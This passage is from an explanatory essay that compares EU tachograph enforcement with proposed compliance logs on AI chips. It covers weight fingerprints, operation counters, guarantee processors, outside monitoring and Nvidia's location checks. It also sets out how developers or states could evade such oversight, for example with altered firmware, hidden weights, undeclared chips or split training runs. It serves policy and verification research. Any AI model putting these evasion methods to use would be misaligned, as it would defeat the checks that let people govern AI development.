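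Once an inspector has downloaded a file, only the law restricts what it can be used for. Legislators have added to the permitted purposes by changing the law, and data that tachographs had already recorded was as easy to read for the new purposes as for the old ones.

The radio link has weakened the protection that distance gave drivers. The data it sends exclude the driver's name, and it still transmits only on request, but there is no limit in that rule on how often requests can be made. A fixed reader like the one on Poland's S7 can query every equipped truck that passes, and each reply includes the registration number and the time. If an authority kept the replies from a network of such readers, it could reconstruct movements that the tachograph may not store. The main safeguard against this is the three-hour deletion rule, which works only if the authority follows it.

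The link has also come to carry more data. Legislators created it to detect manipulation and misuse. The 2016 technical rules also let it carry weight data from trucks with an on-board weighing system. In 2020 legislators added the phrase "exceeding maximum driving time" to the list of permitted data. The technical specifications turned this phrase into five driving-time figures in version 2, so inspectors can read the totals even of drivers who are well within the limits.

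The legal text has not kept up with these changes. Authorities that check any of the 11 laws may now access the radio data under Article 9(3), but Article 9(5) still restricts its use to checking compliance with the tachograph regulation, which doesn't contain the driving limits or the posting rules. Read literally, the two provisions would let an inspector receive a driver's fortnightly total but not use it to enforce the fortnightly limit.

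The deletion period, the ban on automatic penalties and the ban on storing a continuous track have not changed since 2014. Legislators could remove the first two through another amendment alone, because no part of the tachograph enforces them.

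## How would compliance logs on AI chips work?

The proposal closest to a tachograph is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023), named after a language model from the AI company DeepMind. It describes how a government could check what an AI developer had done with its chips, or how one country could check another. The chips would occasionally store fingerprints of the models they were training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each fingerprint came from training it had declared.

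Later designs count computations, add a second processor to each chip or monitor the data centre from outside. But in December 2026, companies and lawmakers were introducing checks mainly on where chips are, rather than on what they compute.

### Fingerprints of a model in training

To train a model, a developer adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. The weights differ after every step, so a copy taken partway through is evidence of one particular training run. Shavit's scheme uses this evidence as follows:

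1. Authorities keep a directory of specialised AI chips and their owners. They follow the chips from the factory through later sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.
2. Each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a fingerprint of it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run. It contains the training data, the program and its settings, and copies of the weights from many points in the run.
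4. An inspector picks chips at random from the directory, checks that nobody has altered them and reads their fingerprints.
5. The developer shows where in a transcript each fingerprint belongs.
6. The inspector tests the transcript by repeating parts of the training, then checks whether the declared run followed the rules.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The same weights always give the same hash, even a tiny change to them gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A common type is 32 bytes, so a year of daily fingerprints would take less than 12 kilobytes. The transcript is far bigger. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes two terabytes, and a thousand copies take two petabytes. The developer would therefore have to store most of the data.

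An undeclared run leaves fingerprints that don't match any transcript. The developer has to explain every fingerprint, so the inspector doesn't have to work out what the hidden model was. Some mismatches could have innocent causes, such as a damaged archive or a model that another company trained. A chip that only runs a finished model would store the fingerprint of that model's final weights, which the developer could match to the end of a declared run.

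A developer could also invent a transcript to fit the fingerprints of a forbidden run, so the inspector repeats part of the training. If the transcript is true, training one stored copy of the weights on the declared data should produce the next stored copy. Repeating 1% of a run that used 10,000 chips for 90 days would take 1,000 chips nine days.

The repeated training won't match the original exactly, because thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to hide a false transcript within that tolerance. Shavit presents this as an open research problem, a new variant of "proof of learning", which means proving that a particular training process produced a model.

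The scheme is meant to keep the weights and the training data confidential, since they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The inspector can take the hashes away, but the tests on the transcript would have to run on computers that both the inspector and the developer trust, and only the result should leave those computers.

This system depends on the chip's firmware. If the owner can replace it with a version that skips snapshots during forbidden runs, the log's entries will be genuine and the log will look complete, but it will be useless because it omits those runs. The chip must therefore run only authorised firmware, and the inspector needs a way to detect whether someone has opened the chip. The firmware also has to find the weights among the other data in memory.

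The scheme covers only large training runs on specialised chips, not consumer devices. If developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power, a growing share of that training will fall outside the scheme.

### How many chips must an inspector read?

Reading every chip in a large data centre would take an enormous amount of work, but a small random sample can be enough. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for forbidden training. The detection formula for truck inspections also works here. If *p* is the share of chips that the developer misused, *s* the chance that a misused chip reveals this when an inspector reads it, and *n* the number of chips read, the chance of finding at least one is:

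1 − (1 − ps)^n

| Chance that a misused chip reveals itself | Chance of detection with 50 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 20% | 64% | 149 |
| 5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The required sample depends on the share of misused chips and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. The results would be practically the same for a million chips with 100,000 misused. Small violations are much harder to find. If the developer misused only 100 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to read the logs of about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip, even if every misused chip's log revealed the misuse.

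One reason a misused chip might reveal nothing is that it takes fingerprints only occasionally. If it takes them at random moments, once every 30 days on average, a forbidden week-long run has about a 21% chance of leaving one on any given chip, and a 90-day run has a 95% chance.

A developer might therefore use more chips to finish sooner, but this makes detection easier. The table shows three ways to do the same amount of forbidden training in a data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming that inspectors read 50 chips at the end and the log keeps every fingerprint.

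| Chips used | Length of the run | Chance that a misused chip has a fingerprint | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 days | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 90 days | 95% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 days | Almost 100% | 39% |

A cheat who uses fewer chips for longer is less likely to be caught, but training the model then takes two and a half years in this example. If inspectors came every three months and checked a new sample of 50 chips each time, their chance of detecting the slow run before it ended would also rise to about 99%.

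These favourable results assume that each chip in the sample is a separate chance to catch the developer. A firmware flaw would break that assumption, because the developer could use it on all 10,000 misused chips. Inspectors would then find nothing even if they read every chip. If there is a 10% chance that the developer has such a flaw, the chance of detection can't exceed 90%, however large the sample.

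Missing entries in the directory have the same effect. If the 10,000 misused chips are in an undeclared warehouse, an inspector who samples the other 90,000 will find no misuse.

### Counting computations

A simpler log would count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power consumption and data transfers to other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter use, but the weakest against a determined cheat. Nvidia designed the counters for finding technical faults, and they can be accessed through the firmware.

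An inspector also can't learn much about a training run from one chip's count alone. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days. Together they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each chip's counter records one ten-thousandth of that total. A chip that spent the 90 days on many small jobs, or on answering users' questions, could have the same count. To apply the threshold, an inspector would have to know which chips worked together and when.

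Sampling is less useful for counters than for fingerprints. One unexplained fingerprint is enough to start an investigation, but inspectors can't tell from 50 ordinary-looking counts whether the chips took part in one huge run or hundreds of small ones.

Two more ambitious designs would put purpose-built security circuits in or around the chip. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to scatter up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would stop the circuits it controls when the allowance ran out. Together, the blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Someone trying to cheat would have to disable many of them, but they would sit on the chip's surface with no protective case around them.

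The other design is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG. It adds a separate "guarantee processor" to the AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-proof case. All instructions and data pass the guarantee processor, so it could count operations without counting any twice and check more complicated rules than a simple meter can. It could also check the raw data inside the case and issue a signed statement of the result, so the data would not have to leave the case.

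A single protected processor is easier to shield than thousands of exposed blocks, but anyone who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published measurements of how much this design would slow the chip either. AI companies pay a great deal for speed, so even a slowdown of a few per cent could lead them to reject it.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof?

A 2024 plan from the think tank CNAS would start with tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections. What a chip recorded would depend on the rule. It might need to record only the licence's status for an operating licence, but it would need to count operations for a computation limit. The manufacturer or regulator would receive licence requests or signed reports over the network, and inspectors would sometimes examine the hardware.

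Ansari also favours tamper evidence, after rating 20 ways of governing AI hardware, from those already available to those that are speculative. A company may be unable or unwilling to open a chip under a microscope and rewire it, but a large country has the laboratories to do it. Requiring that no adversary can ever alter the chip would therefore rule out almost every design. Ansari prefers the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material rather than relying on unbreakable locks.

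The argument is convincing for the hardware, since inspectors can combine a damaged case with other evidence. It is less clear that the nuclear comparison applies to what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power has far more legitimate uses than fissile material. An unexplained kilogram of enriched uranium is alarming in itself, but 10,000 busy chips might be training a forbidden model or translating product reviews. An intact case protects the record of what the chips did, but the record must also contain enough detail to distinguish between such uses.

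Tamper evidence also depends on timely inspection. If a developer opens its chips in January, trains a forbidden model and has it running by June, an inspector who finds the damage in December can prove a violation but can't undo the training. This delay matters much more for a rule meant to prevent one catastrophic use than for a rule whose violations do gradual harm.

None of the purpose-built designs is close to use. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites another review that found no working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had them. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari based the ratings on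 published literature rather than laboratory tests, so they are a better guide to what is missing than to how well a finished device would withstand attack.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) draws on a workshop with specialists from several fields to consider how chips could support verifiable reports on how much computing a training run used, how its chips were arranged and where they were. An outside party would receive these reports without seeing the model or its data. The paper suggests this could make AI development more transparent, but it mostly lists questions that researchers need to answer first.

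### Monitoring from outside the chip

If nobody can yet trust a chip to keep an accurate log, equipment outside the chip could keep the record instead. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, proposes this approach. One advantage is that equipment installed in the building can monitor chips already in use, so inspectors don't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

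*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, a group of chips that work together. The method is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. Rival countries would have serious difficulty agreeing on such a processor, because each would suspect the other of hiding something in any complicated chip it supplied.

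The fingerprints are raw evidence of how the cluster was used. An inspector can compare them with the operator's claims about what data went in and what results came out. Further checks must establish that the declared computation produces those results and that it was allowed. The method doesn't cover undeclared chips, so it also needs something like Shavit's directory.

Cloud companies already keep another outside record of chip use, because they bill customers for it. Ansari rates this source as available now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using it for "compute provisioning audits". Twice a year, cloud providers would report the total number of operations each customer had used, backed by billing and usage records. The reports would go to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls.

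This routine reporting covers a customer's total computing use rather than any particular model. It could show that a restricted customer had used more computing than the rules allow. But the provider compiles the figures, and a customer can spread its work over several providers. A company that uses its own chips has no customer to bill, so this reporting would not cover it.

Other outside signs are even less specific. A facility's electricity meter can show that a large cluster is running, but climate simulations also use a lot of power. According to Ansari, software that analyzes both power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator wasn't trying to hide the training. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise training as something else.

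The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What it records | Who reads the record | What leaves the site | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's fingerprints | Hashes of model weights | Inspectors, from a sample of chips | Hashes and test results | Proposal with open research problems |
| CNAS's tamper-evident chips | Licence status or amount of computing | Manufacturer, regulator or inspectors | Licence requests or signed reports | 18 months to four years of development |
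| FlexHEG | Operations and data transfers | The guarantee processor, which reports the result | A signed statement | Design without a working prototype |
| O'Gara and co-authors' reports | Amount of computing, arrangement and location of chips | An outside party | Statements about these properties | Research questions |
| Existing chip counters | Operations, memory use, power | The operator | Nothing, unless the operator reports it | In use, but not for compliance |
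| Cluster fingerprinting | Data entering and leaving the cluster | Inspectors | Fingerprints for later checks | Published research design |
| Compute provisioning audits | Operations used by each customer | Auditors or the US government | Reports twice a year | Builds on existing billing records |

### What exists in December 2026?

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The stated aim is to help combat smuggling and diversion, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Earlier, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

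Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence estimates their location partly from measurements that running servers send and partly from communication delays. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because a signal can't travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip's reply over fibre arrives within two thousandths of a second of a request, the chip is at most about 200 km away. Someone cheating can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a distant chip's reply arrive sooner.

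In practice, the delay also includes detours in the cable and time spent in network equipment. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia, or one building from the next.

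Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It will also inspect some sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). These visits matter most when a chip stops responding, because a broken chip, one in storage and one on its way to a smuggler all look the same over the network.

A location check and a usage log would catch different violations:

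| Situation | Location check | Usage log |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler moves a chip to a banned country and leaves it online | Detects the move | Reveals nothing until an inspector reaches the chip |
| A banned company rents a chip at an approved site over the internet | Passes | May reveal the training, but not who ordered it |
| The approved owner trains a forbidden model at the approved site | Passes | Can reveal the training |
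| Someone takes a chip offline at an undeclared site | The chip goes silent | Inspectors can't read it |

The second case is a current problem for US export controls. Chinese AI companies have used advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, and the AI Overwatch Act, a bill now before Congress, is meant to prevent this. Martin reports that Nvidia also plans to apply new US rules on remote access to its servers worldwide. The chips in these cases are where they are supposed to be, so knowing their location more precisely wouldn't help.

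Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and was not yet law on 5 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. If it becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to require either location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

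According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, though its announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

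The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection depends only on the plain wording of the text, which lets the department decide whether to use surprise visits.

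The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which probably excludes the fingerprint logs and guarantee processors described above. In any case, the Act's purpose is to find illegally diverted chips, so a chip that stays at its approved address can comply whatever it computes.

The EU's AI Act regulates by amount of computing but relies on developers to report their own figures. When Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026, none of the three had an independent technical way to check whether such figures were accurate or whether developers had left out a training run.

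## Which tachograph lessons carry over to AI chips?

Writers on AI chips usually look to nuclear inspections for a precedent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* models parts of its scheme on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Ansari borrows the agency's standard of tamper evidence. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the tachograph, although in some ways it is closer to a compliance log than nuclear inspections are. Millions of tachographs, mostly owned by private firms, record activity automatically, and people have been making money by defeating the digital version for 20 years.

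### What is a chip's motion sensor?

When a magnet on the gearbox falsifies a tachograph's measurement, the device still encrypts and signs it. A compliance log would have the same weakness if the chip measured the wrong thing. The main proposals are to measure a chip's operations, the contents of its memory or the data it exchanges with other chips.

| Measurement | How a validly signed log could be false | Possible second source |
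|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Altered firmware leaves some operations out of the count | Power use of the servers |
| Model weights in memory | The owner swaps in harmless weights before the snapshot | Repeating part of the declared training |
| Network traffic | Data travel by a cable that nobody monitors | Fingerprints stored on the chips |

One could object that tampering with a tachograph's sensor has no equivalent in AI chips. A tachograph relies on a sensor at the gearbox to detect the truck's movement, whereas a chip does its computing inside the device that logs it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues partly support this view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They expect features built into the chip to leave the smallest margin of error in the long run, because every outside method has to infer what the chip did.

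But rules about AI models concern more than the number of operations. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and different training programs store them in different places. If a developer hides the weights where the firmware doesn't look, the fingerprint is useless even though the chip and its signature are genuine, much as with the magnet. Shavit would take snapshots at random moments so that the owner can't swap the weights in time, but the firmware would still have to find them. Baker and colleagues also point out that the same chip would both do the work and check it, so one flaw could compromise both.

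A second source of evidence should therefore use separate hardware. Baker and colleagues propose taps that copy data from network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. Ideally, either could reveal a violation even if the chip's own log were false, just as a tachograph's satellite receiver can reveal that a magnet is disrupting the motion sensor.

Small errors matter much more for chips than for trucks, however. A tachograph's distance record may be off by 4%, but a driver who has gone 4% farther than recorded is hardly more tired. If power sensors can account for the use of 100,000 chips only to within 4%, the operator could have 4,000 chips doing undeclared work. At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold. The 4% figure for power sensors is only an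 illustration. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

Baker and colleagues think outside sensors are most suitable where a small share of undeclared computing would be tolerable. Greater precision might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. A demonstration device would be much cheaper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that it would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

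### When should a gap count as evidence?

When a tachograph records distance without a driver card, an inspector has a reason to ask who was driving. The law has been less strict about missing records, because the EU court ruling of March 2021 treats several days of missing discs as a single infringement. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could delete the log of a forbidden training run and accept the smaller penalty. To prevent this, the penalty for an unexplained gap would have to be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation it could hide.

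Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. If many of one owner's chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the authorities would investigate whether the owner was lying.

Honest operators lose data too. Heavy Duty Trucking lists tachograph errors that a Swedish hauliers' association reported to the justice authorities. One tachograph recorded driving while the truck was parked in a secured garage, and another switched from "rest" to "other work" in strong winds. Chips would produce far more gaps because there are so many of them. If one in a thousand of a data centre's 100,000 chips failed to store its daily fingerprint, there would be 100 gaps a day, or 36,500 a year, without any cheating.

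Inspectors would have to look for patterns in the gaps in the logs. A hundred gaps scattered around the building would be consistent with faulty equipment. If 10,000 chips in the same part of the building have no entries for the same 90 days, the operator should be able to show why, and the electricity meter should show that those chips were switched off.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that deterrence weakens if cheats can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but that an agreement between states would soon collapse if they treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya proposes running tests to learn which false alarms are typical, then agreeing in advance on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear. The paper leaves the details open because they are partly political. Tachograph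 law has a simple version of this procedure, in which an inspector must stop the truck and confirm a radio warning before anyone can be fined.

Chips could also reveal gaps sooner than tachographs do. An inspector discovers a missing tachograph record only when reading the device. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip sends each fingerprint to a server that the inspectors trust, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The authority would have a copy of the fingerprints that the owner can't alter. If each chip sent one 32-byte fingerprint a day, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send 3.2 megabytes a day.

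This would combine routine reporting of fingerprints with inspection on demand for everything else. The EU has never required anything similar of tachographs, though a vehicle unit could send hashes of its files in the same way. Whoever controls the server could halt the chips, which is a drawback. Another is that some secure data centres have no outside connection, so the fingerprints there would have to stay on the chip.

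Missing chips are a harder problem than missing log entries. A truck without a tachograph still has to use public roads, but an inspector may never find a chip in an undeclared warehouse. Authorities would have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible while few factories can make them. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could do so in 2023.

Inspectors would also need to recognise each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that ordinary serial numbers don't withstand deliberate cheating. It estimates that a more secure identity, based on a secret key or on tiny physical irregularities unique to each chip, is one to three years away. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, suggests that removing the identifier should ideally make the chip unusable.

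### Who would certify and service the chips?

A corrupt workshop can enter a false setting in a tachograph and put a genuine seal on it. The people who write and approve a chip's firmware are in a comparable position. Shavit mentions the risk of a chipmaker and a chip owner agreeing on firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Sometimes the chipmaker and the owner are the same company. Google, for example, designs AI chips and trains its own models on them, so it would have a conflict of interest like that of the German hauliers that ran their own tachograph workshops.

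Data centres offer fewer opportunities for fraud than trucking because they can replace faulty chips instead of repairing them, and chips don't need recalibrating as tachographs do when a truck gets new tyres. But data centres may still need as much oversight of this kind, because the remaining opportunities could do more damage. Corrupt firmware could reach every chip of the same model, whereas a corrupt workshop can falsify records only for the trucks it services. Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on individual chips, which are too laborious to repeat thousands of times.

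Different agencies could certify different aspects of an AI chip, as they do for tachographs. When the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen (2026) approved a new revision of a Stoneridge vehicle unit in April, the security certificate came from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI and the interoperability certificate from the Joint Research Centre's laboratory in Italy. For AI chips, an agency such as BSI could test the security of the log, and another body could test whether the log correctly records the chip's computing.

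BSI already has a method for evaluating security. The European Commission requires tachograph makers to use Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products. BSI (2025) certified an earlier revision of the same vehicle unit under this standard, including its most demanding level of vulnerability testing. Measurement is less developed, because the kilometre was already a settled unit for tachographs but there is no equally settled way to measure a training run. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, suggests a shared body like the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

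Even demanding certification doesn't guarantee security. IRU (2026) reports that vulnerabilities were found in version 2 smart tachographs after they had received type-approval. Baker and colleagues cite a similar case in computing, where a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020.

The certifier may also find it hard to punish a manufacturer. IRU says only two companies effectively supply the European tachograph market, so withdrawing one company's approval could leave hauliers short of equipment. A regulator might be even more reluctant to ban the most widely used AI chip.

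Certification would help much less between rival states. EU countries accept one another's tachograph approvals because they share a legal system and broadly trust one another. The United States and China would have no such reason to trust each other's certificates. Publishing the chip's design helps, and Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use an open design for the part of the chip that verifies its firmware. But outsiders would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in the chemical make-up of a chip's transistors, and Cankaya says even an electron microscope would hardly reveal them.

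Cankaya adds that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the working paper's alternative, each side uses its own processors and the two sides compare results. They would need to trust only simple parts they can inspect, such as the glass splitters that copy the signal in an optical cable.

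### How long would a flaw stay in use?

Motion sensors that were vulnerable to magnets stayed in use for years because EU law let owners keep them. Version 2 tachographs now have a similar problem with software. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists vulnerable versions from both main manufacturers. Updates became mandatory on 15 July 2026 for the Continental model and on 1 September for the Stoneridge one, but owners don't have to install them until the next periodic inspection. trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* adds that any other legally required calibration, such as one after a change of tyre size, also triggers the update.

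A truck with a Stoneridge unit that passed its inspection on 31 August 2026 could therefore keep the vulnerable software until August 2028. BSI certified revision F, the oldest version on the list of safe replacements, in April 2025, so the last trucks could be updated more than three years after a safe replacement was certified. The list contains no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws.

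Cost can add to the delay, because a haulier who has to pay for an update has a reason to wait until the last moment. Stoneridge pays for its updates, while Continental's tachograph business, now called Aumovio, requires hauliers to buy a voucher. IRU objects that hauliers shouldn't have to pay to fix flaws in equipment that the authorities had approved.

A data centre can install new firmware without a workshop visit, so software flaws can be fixed much sooner than in tachographs. But the owner decides when to update. Shavit warns that an owner could run old firmware without logging and update it shortly before an inspection, so the chip should have to prove at an earlier date that it has the new version.

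Flaws in the hardware are much harder to fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Software could probably repair some of them, but with so many found in one year, a compliance log seems unlikely to stay free of flaws for the life of the chip.

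Many older chips don't have the security features that logging would need. Shavit expects these chips to matter less as new chips become faster. But Ansari stresses that developers need less computing every year to train a model of a given ability. If the amount halved each year, a model that takes 10,000 old chips to train today would take 2,500 in two years. Old chips could therefore matter less for training the most advanced models but become more useful for training a model that is dangerous by today's standards.

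### What could inspectors ask a chip from a distance?

Inspectors use the tachograph's radio link to choose which trucks to stop, and chip inspectors could similarly query chips over a network to choose which ones to inspect. A chip might report whether it is running approved firmware, whether its tamper sensors have detected anything and when it last stored a fingerprint. CNAS (2024) reports that Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

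Inspectors would still need to make random visits. Shavit says hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its remote checks. A skilled cheat's chips would therefore pass these checks, just as a well-hidden manipulation device goes undetected by a patrol car's reader.

Developers would object that even a short status report gives away business secrets. If 50,000 chips stored their first fingerprints of a new model in the same week, anyone who saw the reports would learn that a large training run had begun. A closed list of permitted data and a deadline for deleting them would reduce the risk. But tachograph law had both, and legislators later extended the list and allowed authorities to use the data to enforce more laws. AI developers could reasonably expect legislators to loosen the limits on chip data in the same way.

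Full inspection would put more commercial value at risk with AI chips than it does with tachographs. An inspector with a control card can read everything in a tachograph, and the haulier loses little of commercial value. If an inspector could copy a model's weights in the same way, a rival who obtained the copy could run the model without paying to train it.

The proposals therefore try to let inspectors test the data without seeing them:

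- Besides testing transcripts on trusted computers, Shavit would let the developer remove the storage drives from a server and send it to a neutral site, where inspectors would examine the chip.
- Cankaya would keep confidential data inside the developer's building, even in encrypted form. The developer would receive a copy of everything the inspectors' equipment sends out.
- Baker and colleagues would have representatives of the host accompany the inspectors at all times, as they do in nuclear arms control.

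Cankaya describes how a malicious device could still leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, and proposes that both sides agree on how many failures to tolerate. These precautions are far more expensive than a roadside inspector's laptop and control card. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so any agreement would have to give up some of each.

### Public roads and private buildings

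Police can stop a truck without the haulier's permission, but chips stay in private buildings that inspectors would need a legal right to enter. If the building is abroad, they would also need the consent of a government that may have helped the owner cheat. Shavit points to the START arms control treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles because it wanted assurance that the United States was respecting the same limits. A country that buys AI chips but has no advanced AI companies of its own might get less in return for allowing inspections.

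Once inspectors have access, their work could be easier than it is with trucks, because large training runs need thousands of chips working together, usually in a few large data centres. Shavit estimated in 2023 that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide, with a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. By comparison, more than 60,000 officers took part in the EU's checks of driving times in 2021–2022.

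The estimate is probably too low now, because the required number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. But under the same assumptions, even 50 million chips worldwide would need only about 1,200 inspectors.

The advantage depends on training staying concentrated at a few large sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one of these models exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors may have to find many small sites. Truck inspectors also have many scattered vehicles to check, but they can stop them on the road.

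### Defining a forbidden computation

A nine-hour driving limit means the same today as it did in 2006, because drivers still tire at about the same rate. But a limit on training computation becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so regulators would have to keep changing it. They would also have to decide which chips the rules cover. *OHGOOD* cites the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to fall outside US export controls. Vans below 3.5 tonnes similarly fell outside the tachograph rules until the EU extended the rules to them.

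A driver is also a natural unit for adding up hours, and the driver card follows that person from truck to truck. Computing has no such obvious unit. Ansari describes how a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations could appear as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can check, so that a developer couldn't present the second half of a long run as a new one. But developers often have legitimate reasons to continue training an existing model, so the rule would need exceptions, which cheats would try to exploit.

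*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three tasks that a chip might perform: measuring the amount of computing, telling AI from other work, and verifying details such as what the training data contained. The tachograph suggests that the first may be feasible, since it also measures an amount. It is worse at classifying activity, because it relies on the driver to distinguish rest from unloading. It does nothing closely comparable to the third task.

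Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to check for. The amount of computing might be normal, so inspectors would have to judge what users had asked the model to do.

### Who would be cheating?

If hauliers can defeat a certified recorder with modest means, it would be unwise to assume that a chip log alone could withstand a large AI company or a state. A driver may buy a manipulation device for about €3,000 and hope that inspectors don't check behind the gearbox. A large AI company can hire hardware specialists, and a state can use its intelligence services and semiconductor laboratories. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. They could practise on an exact copy of the inspection equipment until the attack worked, then use it in a real inspection.

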